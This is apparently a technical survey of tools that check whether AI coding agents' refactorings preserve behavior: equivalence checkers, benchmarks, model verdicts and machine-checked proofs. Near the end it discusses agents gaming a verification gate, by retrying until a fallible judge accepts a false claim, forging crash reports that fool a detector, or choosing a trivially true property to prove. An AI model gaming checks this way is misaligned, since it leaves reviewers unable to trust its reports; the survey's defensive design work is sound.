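Refactorings were harder for DiffKemp to check. Malík and Vojnar took the latest 42 kernel commits, as of May 2020, whose messages contained "factor" or "refactor". Twenty-two of them changed the code's behavior, for example by adding a safety check or lock, and DiffKemp reported all 22. It confirmed that behavior was unchanged in only half of the 20 true refactorings. In this small sample, a gate that used DiffKemp would have caught every commit wrongly labeled a refactoring, and sent ten harmless changes to a reviewer.

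DiffKemp's verdict of "equal" depends on several assumptions. It considers only sequential runs and assumes that the program's locks keep parallel threads from interfering with each other. It ignores the text of kernel warnings. It also compares enumeration constants by name, and Malík and Vojnar acknowledge that the verdict could be wrong for a program that compares such a constant with a plain number. They regard this case as artificial, but programs often store these numbers in files. If an agent inserts `DRAFT` between `PAID` and `UNPAID`, every later constant gets a new number, and the new version misreads invoices that the old one saved. DiffKemp would treat the renumbered constants as equal. Projects that save such values should switch off the pattern that matches constants by name.

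DiffKemp also needs code that compiles to LLVM's intermediate code, and it covers only the options used in that build. Malík and Vojnar expect that the ten refactorings DiffKemp could not confirm will need heavier formal methods. They suggest running DiffKemp first, so that a slower prover has to check only the remaining fragments.

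## Proving two versions equivalent

If a refactoring changes the compiled code, a gate needs other evidence that the two versions behave the same. An equivalence checker tries to prove that they do for every input, though it may return "unknown". Most use an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers, bits or arrays.

The checker gives both versions the same unknown input and writes a formula that is true only if their results differ. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the versions agree on every input. For the altered condition in the invoice example, the formula is `(balance > 0) ≠ (balance >= 0)`, and its only solution is a balance of 0.

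### A midpoint calculation in Java

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining range. Here are two ways to calculate the middle position:

```java
int mid(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }        // old
int mid(int a, int b) { return a + (b - a) / 2; }    // new
```

In school algebra, the two expressions are equal. In Java, an `int` has 32 bits, so a sum above 2³¹ − 1 overflows and wraps around to a negative number. Division of whole numbers drops the fraction, which rounds toward zero. If the checker encodes these rules, the formula `(a + b) / 2 ≠ a + (b − a) / 2` has many solutions, including these:

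| a | b | Old result | New result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | The old version rounds −1.5 up to −1, while the new one rounds 1.5 down to 1 and adds it to −3 |
| 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ | −2³⁰ | 2³⁰ | The sum 2³¹ overflows to −2³¹ |

Positions in a list are never negative, and the start of a range is never after its end. Adding the condition 0 ≤ a ≤ b to the formula rules out the first counterexample but not the second. With the further condition that a + b does not overflow, the formula has no solution, as this proof shows:

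1. Let d = b − a. Since 0 ≤ a ≤ b, d lies between 0 and b, so the subtraction does not overflow.
2. The sum a + b equals 2a + d. It is not negative and does not overflow, so dividing it by 2 rounds down.
3. Half of 2a is the whole number a, so any fraction comes from d. The old version therefore returns a plus half of d, rounded down.
4. The new version calculates exactly that. Its result is at most b, so it does not overflow either.

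The solver has to reach the same conclusion for up to 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, far too many to run one by one. Instead, it can represent each bit of `a` and `b` as a true-or-false variable and reason about how the bits combine.

Programmers often make this edit to fix the overflow. If an agent makes it and reports "no functional change", the claim is false for lists with more than about a billion items. A gate can report "same if 0 ≤ a ≤ b and a + b does not overflow", but a person or another check must then confirm that every caller meets those conditions.

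### Functions with several paths

Most functions contain conditions, so different inputs take different paths through them. Symbolic execution runs a function on symbols instead of numbers and follows both branches at each condition. For each path, it records which inputs take the path and what the function returns. Take a function that charges a late fee:

```java
int fee(int days) {
    if (days <= 30) return 0;
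    return 5;
}
```

The summary of `fee` is (days ≤ 30 and result = 0) or (days > 30 and result = 5). If an agent rewrites the body as `return days > 30 ? 5 : 0;`, the new summary has the same two cases in a different order. Badihi and colleagues give the solver the formula ¬(M ⇔ M′), where M and M′ are the two summaries. The formula is true when exactly one of the summaries holds, and it has no solution for the rewritten `fee`.

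The number of paths can grow quickly. Ten independent conditions in a row give up to 1,024 paths, and a loop can give an unlimited number.

A checker can avoid comparing summaries by writing a small program that calls both versions with the same arbitrary input and asserts that the results are equal. Any tool that verifies assertions can then attempt the proof, but general-purpose tools do not use the similarity between the versions. According to *Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014), no tool in the recursion category of a 2015 verification competition could prove the equivalence of even the paper's simplest pair, two versions of an integer function called `sum`.

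### Loops

The easiest way to handle a loop is to limit it to k repetitions, as in k-equivalence. CBMC, a verification tool for C, does this and can check whether the limit is high enough by testing whether the loop could continue after k repetitions. A loop over the twelve months of a year cannot continue after 12 repetitions, so a proof with k = 12 covers every run. A loop over the lines of an invoice may have no fixed limit, so the proof covers only invoices with up to k lines.

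Induction avoids the bound. RVT, the regression verification tool that Godlin and Strichman developed, turns each loop into a recursive function, one that calls itself. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, explain the method, which adapts a proof rule from 1971. Suppose an agent rewrites this C function, where `price` looks up a number in a fixed list:

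```c
int total(int n) {                              // old
    if (n <= 0) return 0;
    return price(n) + total(n - 1);
}

int total(int n) {                              // new
    int sum = 0;
    if (n > 0) sum = total(n - 1) + price(n);
    return sum;
}
```

RVT assumes that the inner calls to `total` agree and replaces them in both versions with the same unknown function T. It can also replace `price` with an unknown function P. For n ≤ 0, both versions return 0. For n > 0, the old version returns P(n) + T(n − 1) and the new version returns T(n − 1) + P(n). These sums are equal for any T and P, so the solver finds no counterexample.

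The assumption is valid because a run that finishes has an innermost call, which makes no further calls to `total`. The two versions agree on that call, so they also agree on the call that made it, and so on out to the original call. The proof therefore covers any number of repetitions.

This method works only if both versions make their inner calls with the same arguments. Sayedoff and Strichman describe two functions for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One function calls itself with n − 1 and n − 2, and the other with n − 2 and n − 3. Replacing the first function's call for n − 1 with a copy of its body makes the calls match, and their extended tool can find such replacements automatically. But no such replacement helps if one version adds up a list from the front and the other from the back. The faster version of `totals` has a similar problem,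 because its single pass has no counterpart to the old inner loop.

Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014), in *Automating Regression Verification*, handle some of these cases by searching for a relation between the two runs. In their example, the old function adds the numbers from 1 to n by calling itself and then adding n. The new one passes a running total `s` along with each call, starting from 0. The arguments differ, but at every step

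old(n) + s = new(n, s)

With s = 0, this relation shows that the functions return the same result. The solver found a suitable relation in about three seconds without help from the user. A person or a language model could also propose one, since the solver has to check it anyway.

The tool, Rêve, treats numbers as whole numbers of any size and requires both programs to finish on every input. Under those assumptions, the two midpoint functions are equal whenever 0 ≤ a ≤ b, so a proof that they are equivalent would not account for overflow.

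### Unchanged functions and regression verification

Godlin and Strichman proposed regression verification as a counterpart to regression testing, in which programmers run a new version on old test cases and look for changed outputs. In their first design, the user listed pairs of expressions, such as the outputs of the two versions, that should always have equal values at given points in the code. The tool merged the two versions into one C program and used CBMC to search for an input that broke one of these equalities. The user then decided whether the difference was a fault or an intended change. Because one intended change could produce an enormous number of counterexamples, Godlin and Strichman planned to let users describe the permitted differences with a formula.

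To keep the comparison small, the checker replaces each unchanged function in both versions with the same uninterpreted function, which is an unknown function assumed only to give equal results for equal inputs. The checker then does not have to examine the original function's code, however complicated it is.

The replacement needs care if a function depends on something besides its arguments. Suppose `next_number()` increases a counter and returns it, and an agent makes this edit:

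```c
first = next_number();  second = next_number();    // old
first = next_number();  second = first;            // new
```

If the checker assumes that equal arguments are enough, both calls in the old version must return the same number, since neither has any arguments. It would then pass an edit that gives two invoices the same number. Godlin and Strichman avoid this mistake by including global variables, which any function in the program can use:

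(equal arguments and equal values in every global variable that the function reads) → (equal results and equal values in every global variable that it writes)

The counter has changed by the second call, so the checker can no longer treat the results as equal, and it rejects the edit.

RVT first compares the functions that call no others, then works up through their callers. When it proves a changed function equivalent to the old one, it can hide that function too. Without such a proof, an edit to one low-level function complicates the comparison of every function that depends on it.

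The original design did not solve the problem of comparing pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses. Two versions can keep identical data at different addresses, so comparing the addresses shows a difference that doesn't matter.

### Removing common code and focusing on the edit

Hiding code also hides facts that the proof may need. ARDiff, a Java tool by Badihi and colleagues, first replaces all common code with unknown functions, then restores it piece by piece. In a simplified version of their example, both versions contain `acc = 200;` and the same complicated loop that calculates `bess`. The edit changes `res / (200 + bess)` to `res / (acc + bess)`.

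With all the common code hidden, the solver can give `acc` the value 7, which causes a false alarm. ARDiff then selects a statement to restore, giving priority to those that seem to matter to the comparison, are outside loops, and contain little difficult arithmetic, such as multiplication or powers. Here it restores `acc = 200;` and proves the versions equal without examining the loop.

ARDiff solved 63 equivalent pairs. It had to restore some common code for 28 of them, and 60 of the 63 results did not depend on a loop bound. An earlier method, which hides all common code and never restores any, solved 35 equivalent pairs. ARDiff took an average of 50 seconds per equivalent pair and 133 seconds per non-equivalent pair, including pairs on which it reached the five-minute limit.

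*PEQcheck* (Jakobs, 2021) compares only the changed segment of a function. It identifies the variables that the segment modifies and that later code may read, because only these can affect the result. It then generates a small program that runs the old and new segments on the same inputs and asserts that these variables end up equal. Jakobs proved that if every segment passes, the complete programs return the same results whenever both finish.

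Limiting the check to a segment can cause false alarms, because the check may include values that never reach the segment when the whole program runs. If the segment is the line that calculates the midpoint, PEQcheck's analysis includes a = −3 even though the search around that line never uses a negative position. Choosing the segments also takes judgment, and Jakobs marked them by hand. A gate could take them from the diff, but Jakobs warns that treating every changed statement as a separate segment would probably make many equivalent programs look different.

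The table shows the results for 18 pairs of sequential programs, 12 of them equivalent, with a limit of five minutes.

| What PEQcheck compared | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed segments | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Complete functions | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Most verdicts on segments took less than ten seconds of proving time, and the slowest took 55 seconds. PEQcheck detected all six changes in behavior when it compared segments. For 26 pairs in which one version ran partly in parallel, it gave 12 correct verdicts when comparing segments but only four when comparing complete programs. Many of the other attempts ended in errors or without a result.

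### Pointers and memory

Much C code works on linked data, such as a customer record that points to a list of invoices. In 2011, Ramos and Engler, in *Practical, low-effort equivalence verification of real code*, presented UC-KLEE, which compares two C functions without requiring the user to construct such data. It proceeds as follows:

1. It gives the old function unknown arguments and runs it symbolically.
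2. When the function follows an unknown pointer, UC-KLEE creates a block of memory with unknown contents at that address. It also explores the case in which the pointer is null, meaning that it points to nothing.
3. At the end of each path, it saves the state of memory, restores the original state and runs the new function on the same inputs.
4. It compares the return values and all memory that the program can reach through them or the arguments. Addresses may differ if the data they lead to is the same.

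If both functions crash with the same error, UC-KLEE counts their behavior as equal. If only one crashes, it reports a difference.

Two versions of a function can return different values and both be correct. The C function `isdigit`, for example, returns zero for "no" and any other number for "yes". Ramos and Engler wrote a five-line filter that turned every "yes" into 1 and ignored inputs that the C standard forbids. It removed all the unwanted differences for `isdigit` and 11 similar functions.

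Ramos and Engler used UC-KLEE to compare hundreds of functions from two widely used C libraries. For 150 distinct pairs, it explored every path and proved the functions equivalent for inputs of up to eight bytes. It also found many errors in the libraries, although both were mature and heavily tested. Ramos and Engler also compared functions with themselves, so that any difference had to come from the tools. This revealed many errors in UC-KLEE and a serious one in LLVM's optimizer. A gate could test its own checker in the same way.

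UC-KLEE can miss a difference that appears only when the input is longer than eight bytes. It also doesn't compare global variables that can't be reached through an argument or the return value. Because it gives each unknown pointer a separate block of memory, it may miss behavior that occurs only when blocks overlap. For example, replacing `memmove` with `memcpy` is safe for separate blocks but can corrupt data in overlapping ones.

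Effects outside memory, such as writing to a file or sending an email, need similar treatment. A checker can record each effect in a list and require both versions to produce the same list. If it doesn't record them, it can report two versions as equivalent even though only one sends the email.

### How many pairs the tools decide

In 2021, Badihi, Li and Rubin published *EqBench*, a common test collection for equivalence checkers. It has 147 equivalent and 125 non-equivalent pairs of programs, each in both C and Java. The programs range from 4 to 168 lines and average about 27. Almost 60% contain a loop, and a similar share contain nonlinear arithmetic, such as multiplying two variables, which is difficult for solvers.

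Some pairs came from earlier collections. For the rest, Badihi and colleagues edited existing programs, mostly numerical routines, choosing the place and type of each change at random. They made equivalent versions by extracting variables, simplifying conditions and adding code with no effect, and non-equivalent versions with edits such as changing `<` to `<=`. Every non-equivalent pair they made comes with an input that shows the difference. A second researcher reviewed the equivalent pairs, but Charalambous and colleagues found nine wrong labels in what appears to be this collection.

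*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) describes EqBench as too small and too uniform for testing language models. The similarly named *EquiBench* (2025) serves that purpose with 2,400 pairs. For equivalence checkers, the more important weakness is that the new pairs contain artificial edits rather than changes from real projects.

The most detailed comparison of tools uses ARDiff's earlier Java collection, which forms the core of EqBench. In *PASDA*, Glock, Pichler and Pinzger (2023) ran four methods on the collection's 141 pairs, with time limits from ten seconds to one hour. Their tool, PASDA, groups inputs by the path they take through the code and tries to reach a verdict on each group. The arrows in the table show how the results changed when the limit rose from ten seconds to one hour.

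| Method | Proved equal, of 73 | Proved different, of 68 | Undecided after an hour, of 141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASDA | 38 → 51 | 48 → 53 | 37 |
| ARDiff | 45 → 49 | 33 → 37 | 55 |
| PASDA's first pass only | 34 → 42 | 48 → 53 | 46 |
| Hiding all common code | 30 → 30 | 21 → 21 | 90 |

None of the methods wrongly reported a pair as "equal" or "different". ARDiff solved fewer pairs than in its developers' test. Glock and colleagues used different settings and fixed two faults that had made ARDiff wrongly report differences.

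The median running time was between two and five seconds for every method and every limit. A few hard pairs used most of the time, so the averages ranged from 300 to 700 seconds with a one-hour limit. Making PASDA's time limit 360 times as long let it decide only 18 more pairs. A gate should therefore stop after a minute or so and use another kind of evidence for whatever remains undecided.

When PASDA cannot decide, it may report "maybe equivalent", meaning that it proved the two versions equivalent for some groups of inputs and found no sign of a difference for the others. With the ten-second limit, 38 pairs got this label and 10 of them were different, so a gate should not treat "maybe equivalent" as a pass.

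These rates do not transfer directly to agents' edits. The collection is harder than typical business software because it has far more difficult arithmetic, but also easier because its programs use only whole numbers and decimals, without text, arrays or recursion. Glock and colleagues doubt that the results apply to larger, real programs.

### Proofs with and without a bound

"Proved equivalent" covers different sets of runs in different tools:

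| Method | Runs that a pass covers |
|---|---|
| Solver on code without loops | Every input that meets the stated conditions |
| CBMC with loop bound k | Runs with at most k repetitions, or every run if CBMC also proves that k is high enough |
| RVT | Every input on which both versions finish |
| Rêve | Every input, provided that numbers never overflow and both versions always finish |
| ARDiff | Every input, provided that both versions always finish; only runs within the bound if it had to limit a loop |
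| PEQcheck | Every input on which both versions finish, if the verifier it uses has no bound of its own |
| UC-KLEE | The paths it explored, which in the experiment included all paths for inputs of up to eight bytes |

PEQcheck's results for parallel programs hold only within narrow limits, because Jakobs restricted the random inputs to values from −5 to 5 and the programs to two threads. All these guarantees also assume that the solver is correct and that the checker translates the program accurately, including its arithmetic.

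A proof that covers only runs that finish can still succeed for an edit that makes a program hang, such as changing `balance > 0` back to `balance != 0` in the `installments` function. A gate needs a separate proof that the new version finishes whenever the old one does, or at least a test with a time limit.

A bounded proof is still useful because it covers every combination of values within its limits, including rare ones that a tester would not think of. But the gate has to report the bound with the result. For example, a proof that two versions are equal for texts of up to eight bytes is strong evidence for a function that reads two-letter country codes but weak evidence for one that reads postal addresses.

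### Agent tasks that fall outside

These tools work best on a single function that calculates a result from its arguments, such as a price rule, a date conversion or a complicated condition, but many ordinary requests to coding agents involve other kinds of code.

**Concurrency.** In a multithreaded program, another thread may change a variable while a function is running. Chaki and colleagues point out that this makes it much harder to prove equivalence one pair of functions at a time. PEQcheck can compare a segment that contains parallel code, but not one inside a larger parallel section. An agent that moves a line out of a lock may therefore introduce a fault that none of these tools would find.

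A checker can treat a database query as an unknown function of the query's text and the database's contents. This works if both versions send the same queries in the same order. If an agent replaces a hundred small queries with one large one, the checker needs a model of the query language, and possibly of what other users do to the database between queries.

Some programs use reflection to choose a function while running, based on a name in a string or settings file. The checker can't determine which code to compare unless the set of possible names is small and known.

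**Dynamic languages.** In Python, the midpoint edit is correct for all whole numbers if the code uses `//`, because `//` always rounds down and Python's whole numbers do not overflow. But the function does not require whole numbers. If `a` and `b` are both 0.5, `(a + b) // 2` gives 0.0, while `a + (b - a) // 2` gives 0.5. The arguments could also be objects with their own definitions of `+`. A checker for Python therefore needs reliable type declarations, or it has to consider many kinds of input that never occur. One research tool, CLEVER, accepts Python, but the programs in its benchmark average fewer than ten lines.

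When working on a whole repository, an agent may move functions between files, change their parameters and split classes in one task. RVT needs a mapping from old functions to new ones. PASDA requires both versions to take the same number and types of arguments, so even an added optional parameter needs a small adapter. Separate commits also help here, if it is obvious in each one which old function corresponds to which new one.

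*Understanding Large-scale Codebase Refactoring through Semantic-aware Differencing* describes a company that turns machine-generated COBOL code, written in an old business language, into code that people can maintain. Its customers wanted evidence that the new programs still behaved the same, but often had few or no tests. The researchers built a tool that compares the order of conditions, jumps and database queries in the two versions. It ignores all other statements, a compromise that may be necessary to handle a large codebase.

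This is a reasonable choice for that company, since only 17 of its 140 rewriting rules change individual statements. A coding agent doesn't follow a fixed set of rules. If it changed an addition to a subtraction while restructuring a program, the tool would still report that the two versions match.

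## Model verdicts and machine-checked proofs

Equivalence checkers leave many pairs of programs undecided, and they can't handle much of the code in an ordinary repository. A language model can read nearly any code, so a gate could use one to judge whether an edit preserves behavior. The model can output a verdict ("same" or "different"), an argument in a fixed format, or a proof that a separate program checks. Only the proof lets the gate rely on the checker instead of the model's judgment.

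### Asking for a verdict

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested model verdicts on pairs of patches that different agents had written for the same bug. Another agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, had to decide whether the two patches in each pair would give the same test results. It could read the repository and its tests and run small scripts of its own, but could not run the project's code.

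One pair changed how Django, a Python web framework, prints a year as two digits. For the year 476, the result should be "76":

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # patch 2
```

When the agent could reason freely, it answered that the patches were equivalent. It assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, which turns 476 into "0476", whose last two characters are "76". But the file containing this code defines its own `format` function, which expects a date. Patch 1 therefore crashes, while patch 2 works.

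### Structured arguments

Ugare and Chandra then gave the agent a template to fill in, which they call a certificate. It has five parts:

1. A definition of "equivalent" for this task.
2. The premises: what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each relevant test, a prediction of whether it passes with each patch, supported by a trace through the code.
4. Either a test on which the patches differ or an argument that there is none.
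5. A conclusion that applies the definition to the predicted results.

With the template, the agent looked up `format`, found the definition in Django's own file, and correctly answered that the patches differ. Ugare and Chandra call this method semi-formal reasoning, because the agent has to give evidence for each claim but writes in ordinary language.

On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. The published percentages imply that 100 of these pairs were equivalent and 70 were not. False alarms fell from 22 to 7, but missed differences fell only from 15 to 12, so a gate using the template would still have passed about one in six of the pairs that differed. The template also raised the agent's average number of steps from 10 to 28.

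In another test, the agent compared 200 patches, half of them correct, with the project's official fixes. Its accuracy was 93.0% with the template and 87.0% without it, while a simple measure of text similarity reached 73% at its best setting. The 78% and 93% in the paper's summary come from different sets of patches. The template added about 11 points on the difficult pairs and 6 points in this test.

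In some of the remaining errors, the agent did not follow the code all the way through, despite instructions to do so. In others, it guessed what a library function does from its name, or noticed a real difference and dismissed it as irrelevant. A detailed argument can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a separate test, the agent was asked whether a program needed a check for a missing directory name. It traced five functions and found a case that seemed to require the check, but overlooked other code that already handled that case.

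### Why agreement on tests is weaker than equivalence

Ugare and Chandra count two patches as equivalent if every test in the project's suite has the same pass or fail result with both. They chose this definition because full equivalence is undecidable and running the tests shows whether the agent was right.

This definition is much weaker than "no functional change". In the invoice example, if no test uses a balance of exactly zero, the versions with `balance > 0` and `balance >= 0` count as equivalent, so even an agent that never made a mistake would pass the edit. The definition also ignores how a test fails, so a patch that returns a wrong total can count as equivalent to one that crashes.

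The intended use is training coding agents, where developers need to judge huge numbers of patches and want to avoid setting up each repository to run its tests. A gate usually has a working build already, so it can run the tests instead of using a model to predict the results.

### Results on newer patches

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of template on a harder task. The agent saw one patch and the tests, with no official fix for comparison, and had to predict whether the patch would pass all the tests. Half of the patches in each set were acceptable, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The table shows the accuracy.

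| Model and method | 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live | 200 patches from DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, free-form | 69.5% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, template | 68.8% | 69.0% |
| GLM-5, free-form | 54.7% | 48.5% |
| GLM-5, template | 53.1% | 49.5% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between methods mean little. GLM-5 did poorly because it accepted nearly every patch, with or without the template. These results show that the 93% figure does not carry over to a gate without an official fix, but they don't contradict it, since the agent had less information.

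He and colleagues also built a system in which an ordinary program manages the certificate. The program rejects citations of lines that don't exist, and it rejects a verdict of "accepted" if the model has predicted that a test will fail. The system raised GLM-5's accuracy on SWE-bench-Live to 63.0%, but raised Opus 4.8's only to 70.8%. The program can confirm that a cited line exists, but not that the line does what the model claims. In the Django example, a model could cite the correct definition of `format` and still misdescribe it.

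### Why the author of a proof does not matter

A program can check every step of a formal proof. If the checker is sound, any claim it accepts is true, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a careless model or a model trying to deceive its user. A bad author can still waste computing time. He et al. trace this arrangement to *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula described in 1997, in which an untrusted party supplies a proof and a small program checks it.

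A fallible judge gives much weaker protection, because coding agents usually revise their work until it passes. Suppose a judge accepts one false claim in 100, and its mistakes are independent. After n false claims, the chance that it has accepted at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For n = 50, this is about 40%. With a sound checker, the chance stays at zero regardless of the number of attempts.

Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, used this arrangement to shorten existing proofs and make them faster to check. The proofs are in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Qwen model proposes replacements, and the system keeps one only if it is an improvement and every required version of Lean accepts it. The final proofs for 60 problems passed all 127 required checks, so nobody had to judge the model's mathematical reasoning.

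A program can also check a model's claim that code is faulty. He and colleagues asked an agent to confirm suspected bugs by writing small programs that trigger them. A separate checker ran each attempt and looked for a crash at the suspected line. On 142 pairs of faulty and repaired Java code, the checker confirmed the bug in all the faulty versions and in none of the repaired ones, although the agent had submitted attempts for 138 of the repaired versions. A model that reports a difference between two versions should likewise supply a counterexample that the gate can run.

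### Contracts proposed by a model

Charalambous and colleagues use a language model to help compare two versions of a C function. The model writes a contract, which is a partial description of what the old version does, and a verifier called ESBMC checks it. In their box example, the old version of `shrink` trims only the width, while the new one also trims the height:

```c
void shrink(const box_t *b, box_t *o) {
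    o->w = b->w - 2;
    o->h = b->h;          // new version: b->h - 2
}
```

The caller, `usable_width`, reads only the width, so the contract can leave the height open:

```c
requires \valid(b) && \valid(o);   // both pointers are usable
assigns  o->w, o->h;               // nothing else changes
ensures  o->w == b->w - 2;         // the width shrinks by 2
```

The check has two steps:

1. **Enforcement:** ESBMC tries to prove that the old `shrink` always satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, the model sees the counterexample and can revise the contract, with at most five rounds of revision.
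2. **Comparison:** ESBMC replaces the old function with the contract, runs the new function on the same unknown input, and tries to prove that the widths are equal.

For a box 10 units wide and 6 high, the contract allows any result with a width of 8. The new version returns a box 8 units wide and 4 high. Its width matches that of every allowed result, so the check passes. ESBMC proves that the check also passes for all other boxes.

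A wrong contract does not lead to a wrong pass. If the model writes `b->w - 3`, enforcement fails. If it leaves out the `ensures` line, enforcement succeeds, but the contract allows any width, so the comparison raises a false alarm about a difference that the old function could never produce. A contract whose `requires` line can never be true would pass enforcement without testing anything, so the tool checks for this case and reports it as inconclusive.

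Charalambous and colleagues prove a theorem that justifies the method. In the simplified version below, each function has one result per input, and C(x) is the set of results the contract allows for x. An input is in scope if the old version handles it without a safety error, such as dividing by zero or reading outside an array.

1. If the old version finishes on x, then old(x) is in C(x).
2. For every x in scope, every result in C(x) agrees with new(x) on everything the observer reads.

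If both conditions hold, then for every x in scope, old(x) and new(x) agree on everything the observer reads. This is because the old result is in C(x) by condition 1, and condition 2 covers every result in C(x).

The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- **Termination:** Both versions finish. If the new version hangs on some input, there is no new result to compare, so condition 2 cannot fail there and the edit can pass.
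- **Memory:** A function that passes enforcement writes only to the places listed under `assigns`, even if two pointers lead to the same memory.
- **Verifier:** ESBMC is sound, so everything it certifies is true.

The team ran the tool on EqBench's 272 C pairs, first without contracts and then with contracts that a model wrote for the pairs still undecided. The table shows the results, scored against EqBench's own labels.

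| Contracts written by | Pairs decided | Correct | False alarms | False proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

The false alarms include correct verdicts on the nine pairs that EqBench wrongly labels as equivalent. The one false proof is for a pair whose versions agree on every input where the old version finishes. This satisfies the tool's own definition of equivalence but not full equivalence, which "no functional change" requires.

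Even with contracts, the tool left more than 60% of the pairs undecided, which is a bigger problem for a gate than the single false proof. The contracts added between 7 and 11 correct verdicts per model, all of them "different", so on this collection they helped expose changes in behavior but never helped confirm that a refactoring was safe.

### Equivalence proofs written by models

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, asked models to write the whole proof. Each proof consists of claims about pairs of fragments, one from each program, in the form

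C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′

This means that if the two programs' variables satisfy the relation Φ before the fragments C and D run, either both fragments run forever, or both finish and the variables satisfy Φ′. For example, let C be `x := x + 1` and D be `y := y + 2`, and let both relations be y = 2x. The claim is true if y = 2x implies y + 2 = 2(x + 1), which a solver can confirm.

The checker also confirms that when one pair of fragments follows another, the relation that holds after the earlier pair implies the relation required by the later one. For a loop, the model must find a relation that is true at the start and stays true after each repetition.

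One of the paper's examples shows why this precision matters. A program calculates a row of pixels in a fractal image, and for each pixel it sets `x` and `y` to zero and then updates them repeatedly. The old version resets them at the end of a pixel if another one follows, while the new version resets them at the start of the next pixel. In a free-form answer, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly concluded that the two versions were equivalent, but it wrongly claimed that `x` and `y` had the same values in both versions at the start of every outer-loop iteration. In one run, `(x, y)` was (0, 0) at that point in the old version but still (5, 0) in the new one.

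The checker rejects a proof that uses this claim. Opus eventually produced an accepted proof, with 87 steps in all, by distinguishing three cases at the top of the outer loop:

| Moment | Old version's `x` and `y` | New version's `x` and `y` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pixel | Zero | Zero |
| Between two pixels | Zero | Possibly left over from the previous pixel |
| After the last pixel | Equal to the new version's | Equal to the old version's |

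Wang and colleagues tested five models on 200 pairs of programs, 100 in each of two small languages invented for the study. One language replaces familiar symbols such as `+` with unusual ones. The other also reverses conditions, so that a loop continues while its condition is false. These changes made it harder for the models to rely on programming habits.

Each model first wrote a proof without help. In the assisted version, it received reports of errors such as misapplied rules and false claims, and could revise the whole proof up to twice. It could also try to prove claims it had at first only assumed.

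| Model | Proofs accepted without feedback | Proofs accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | More than 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40% | About 50% |
| All five | 56.4% | 79.7% |

The last figure for Qwen is inferred from the total and the other models' results. The whole study, including several other tests, cost about $3,900, or roughly $4 for each model on each pair.

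The researchers kept only pairs that a solver had confirmed were equivalent, so a program that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100% on the 200 pairs. The models' free-form verdicts were right in 90.6% of cases. The study therefore shows how well models can prove equivalence between equivalent pairs, but it doesn't measure how often they would notice that a pair is not equivalent.

Some individual proof steps did contain false claims. In one, GLM-5.3 compared a loop that calculates `w := c * f` with one that calculates `w := c * 2`. The results match if `f` is 2, but the model left `f = 2` out of its relation. With c = −3 and f = −1, the results are 3 and −6.

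Wang and colleagues also asked each model to judge claims from its own proofs. The models agreed with the solver on 98.8% of the claims, but most of the claims were true. Of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted, the models accepted 27, or 6.6%. A gate that let a model check its own proof would have missed those 27 false claims.

A proof may also fail even when all its claims are true. The solver confirmed every assumed claim in 542 first attempts, but 32 of those attempts contained a false connection between claims. GPT-6 Luna wrote 23 of the 32, and in these the result of one fragment usually did not guarantee what the next one required. A reviewer who checked each claim separately could easily miss such errors.

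### What users still have to trust

Wang and colleagues prove that their method is sound for deterministic languages, provided the proof rules and the solver are sound and any remaining assumptions are true. Models can leave parts of a proof as assumptions for the solver to check. In the accepted first attempts by GPT-6 Luna and Qwen, these parts covered about 94% of the program statements, compared with 16% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

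A gate works the same way whether the model or the solver does the work, but if the solver does it, the solver's limits apply to most of the proof. In this study, the solver usually worked with 16-bit numbers and followed loops for 10 to 80 repetitions. For some difficult claims, it checked only starting values from −7 to 7. A false claim that first fails at the hundredth repetition could therefore pass. "Accepted" here means that the solver found no error within those limits, which is a weaker guarantee than the theorem states.

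A checker may also catch honest mistakes but miss deliberate deception. He and colleagues tried to fool their crash detector with forged crash reports and found two that the detector alone would have accepted. No agent in their tests had produced such a forgery, but if the detector is used as a gate, an agent that keeps retrying may eventually find one.

A checker relies on mathematical rules that describe what each instruction in the programming language does. Its verdict applies to the real program only if these rules match the real compiler or interpreter. The complete rules for Wang and colleagues' languages fit into a prompt, while Python's would be far longer. To judge the Django patches, a checker would need Python's rules for deciding which function named `format` a line refers to, and a description of the Django code that line calls. Ugare and Chandra chose ordinary language for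 their certificates because they consider it impractical to formalize repositories that combine many languages and frameworks.

The checker proves only the statement it is given, which may be weaker than what the user wants. For example, a pass for `usable_width` gives no assurance to a caller that reads the box's height. The tool by Charalambous and colleagues compares side effects only where a function writes through its pointer parameters, so it can miss a new write to a global variable.

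The agent should not choose the property to prove, since it could choose one that is trivially true. If the property is equivalence, the gate can generate it from the two versions: for every x, old(x) = new(x). A person still has to choose the observer and the permitted inputs.

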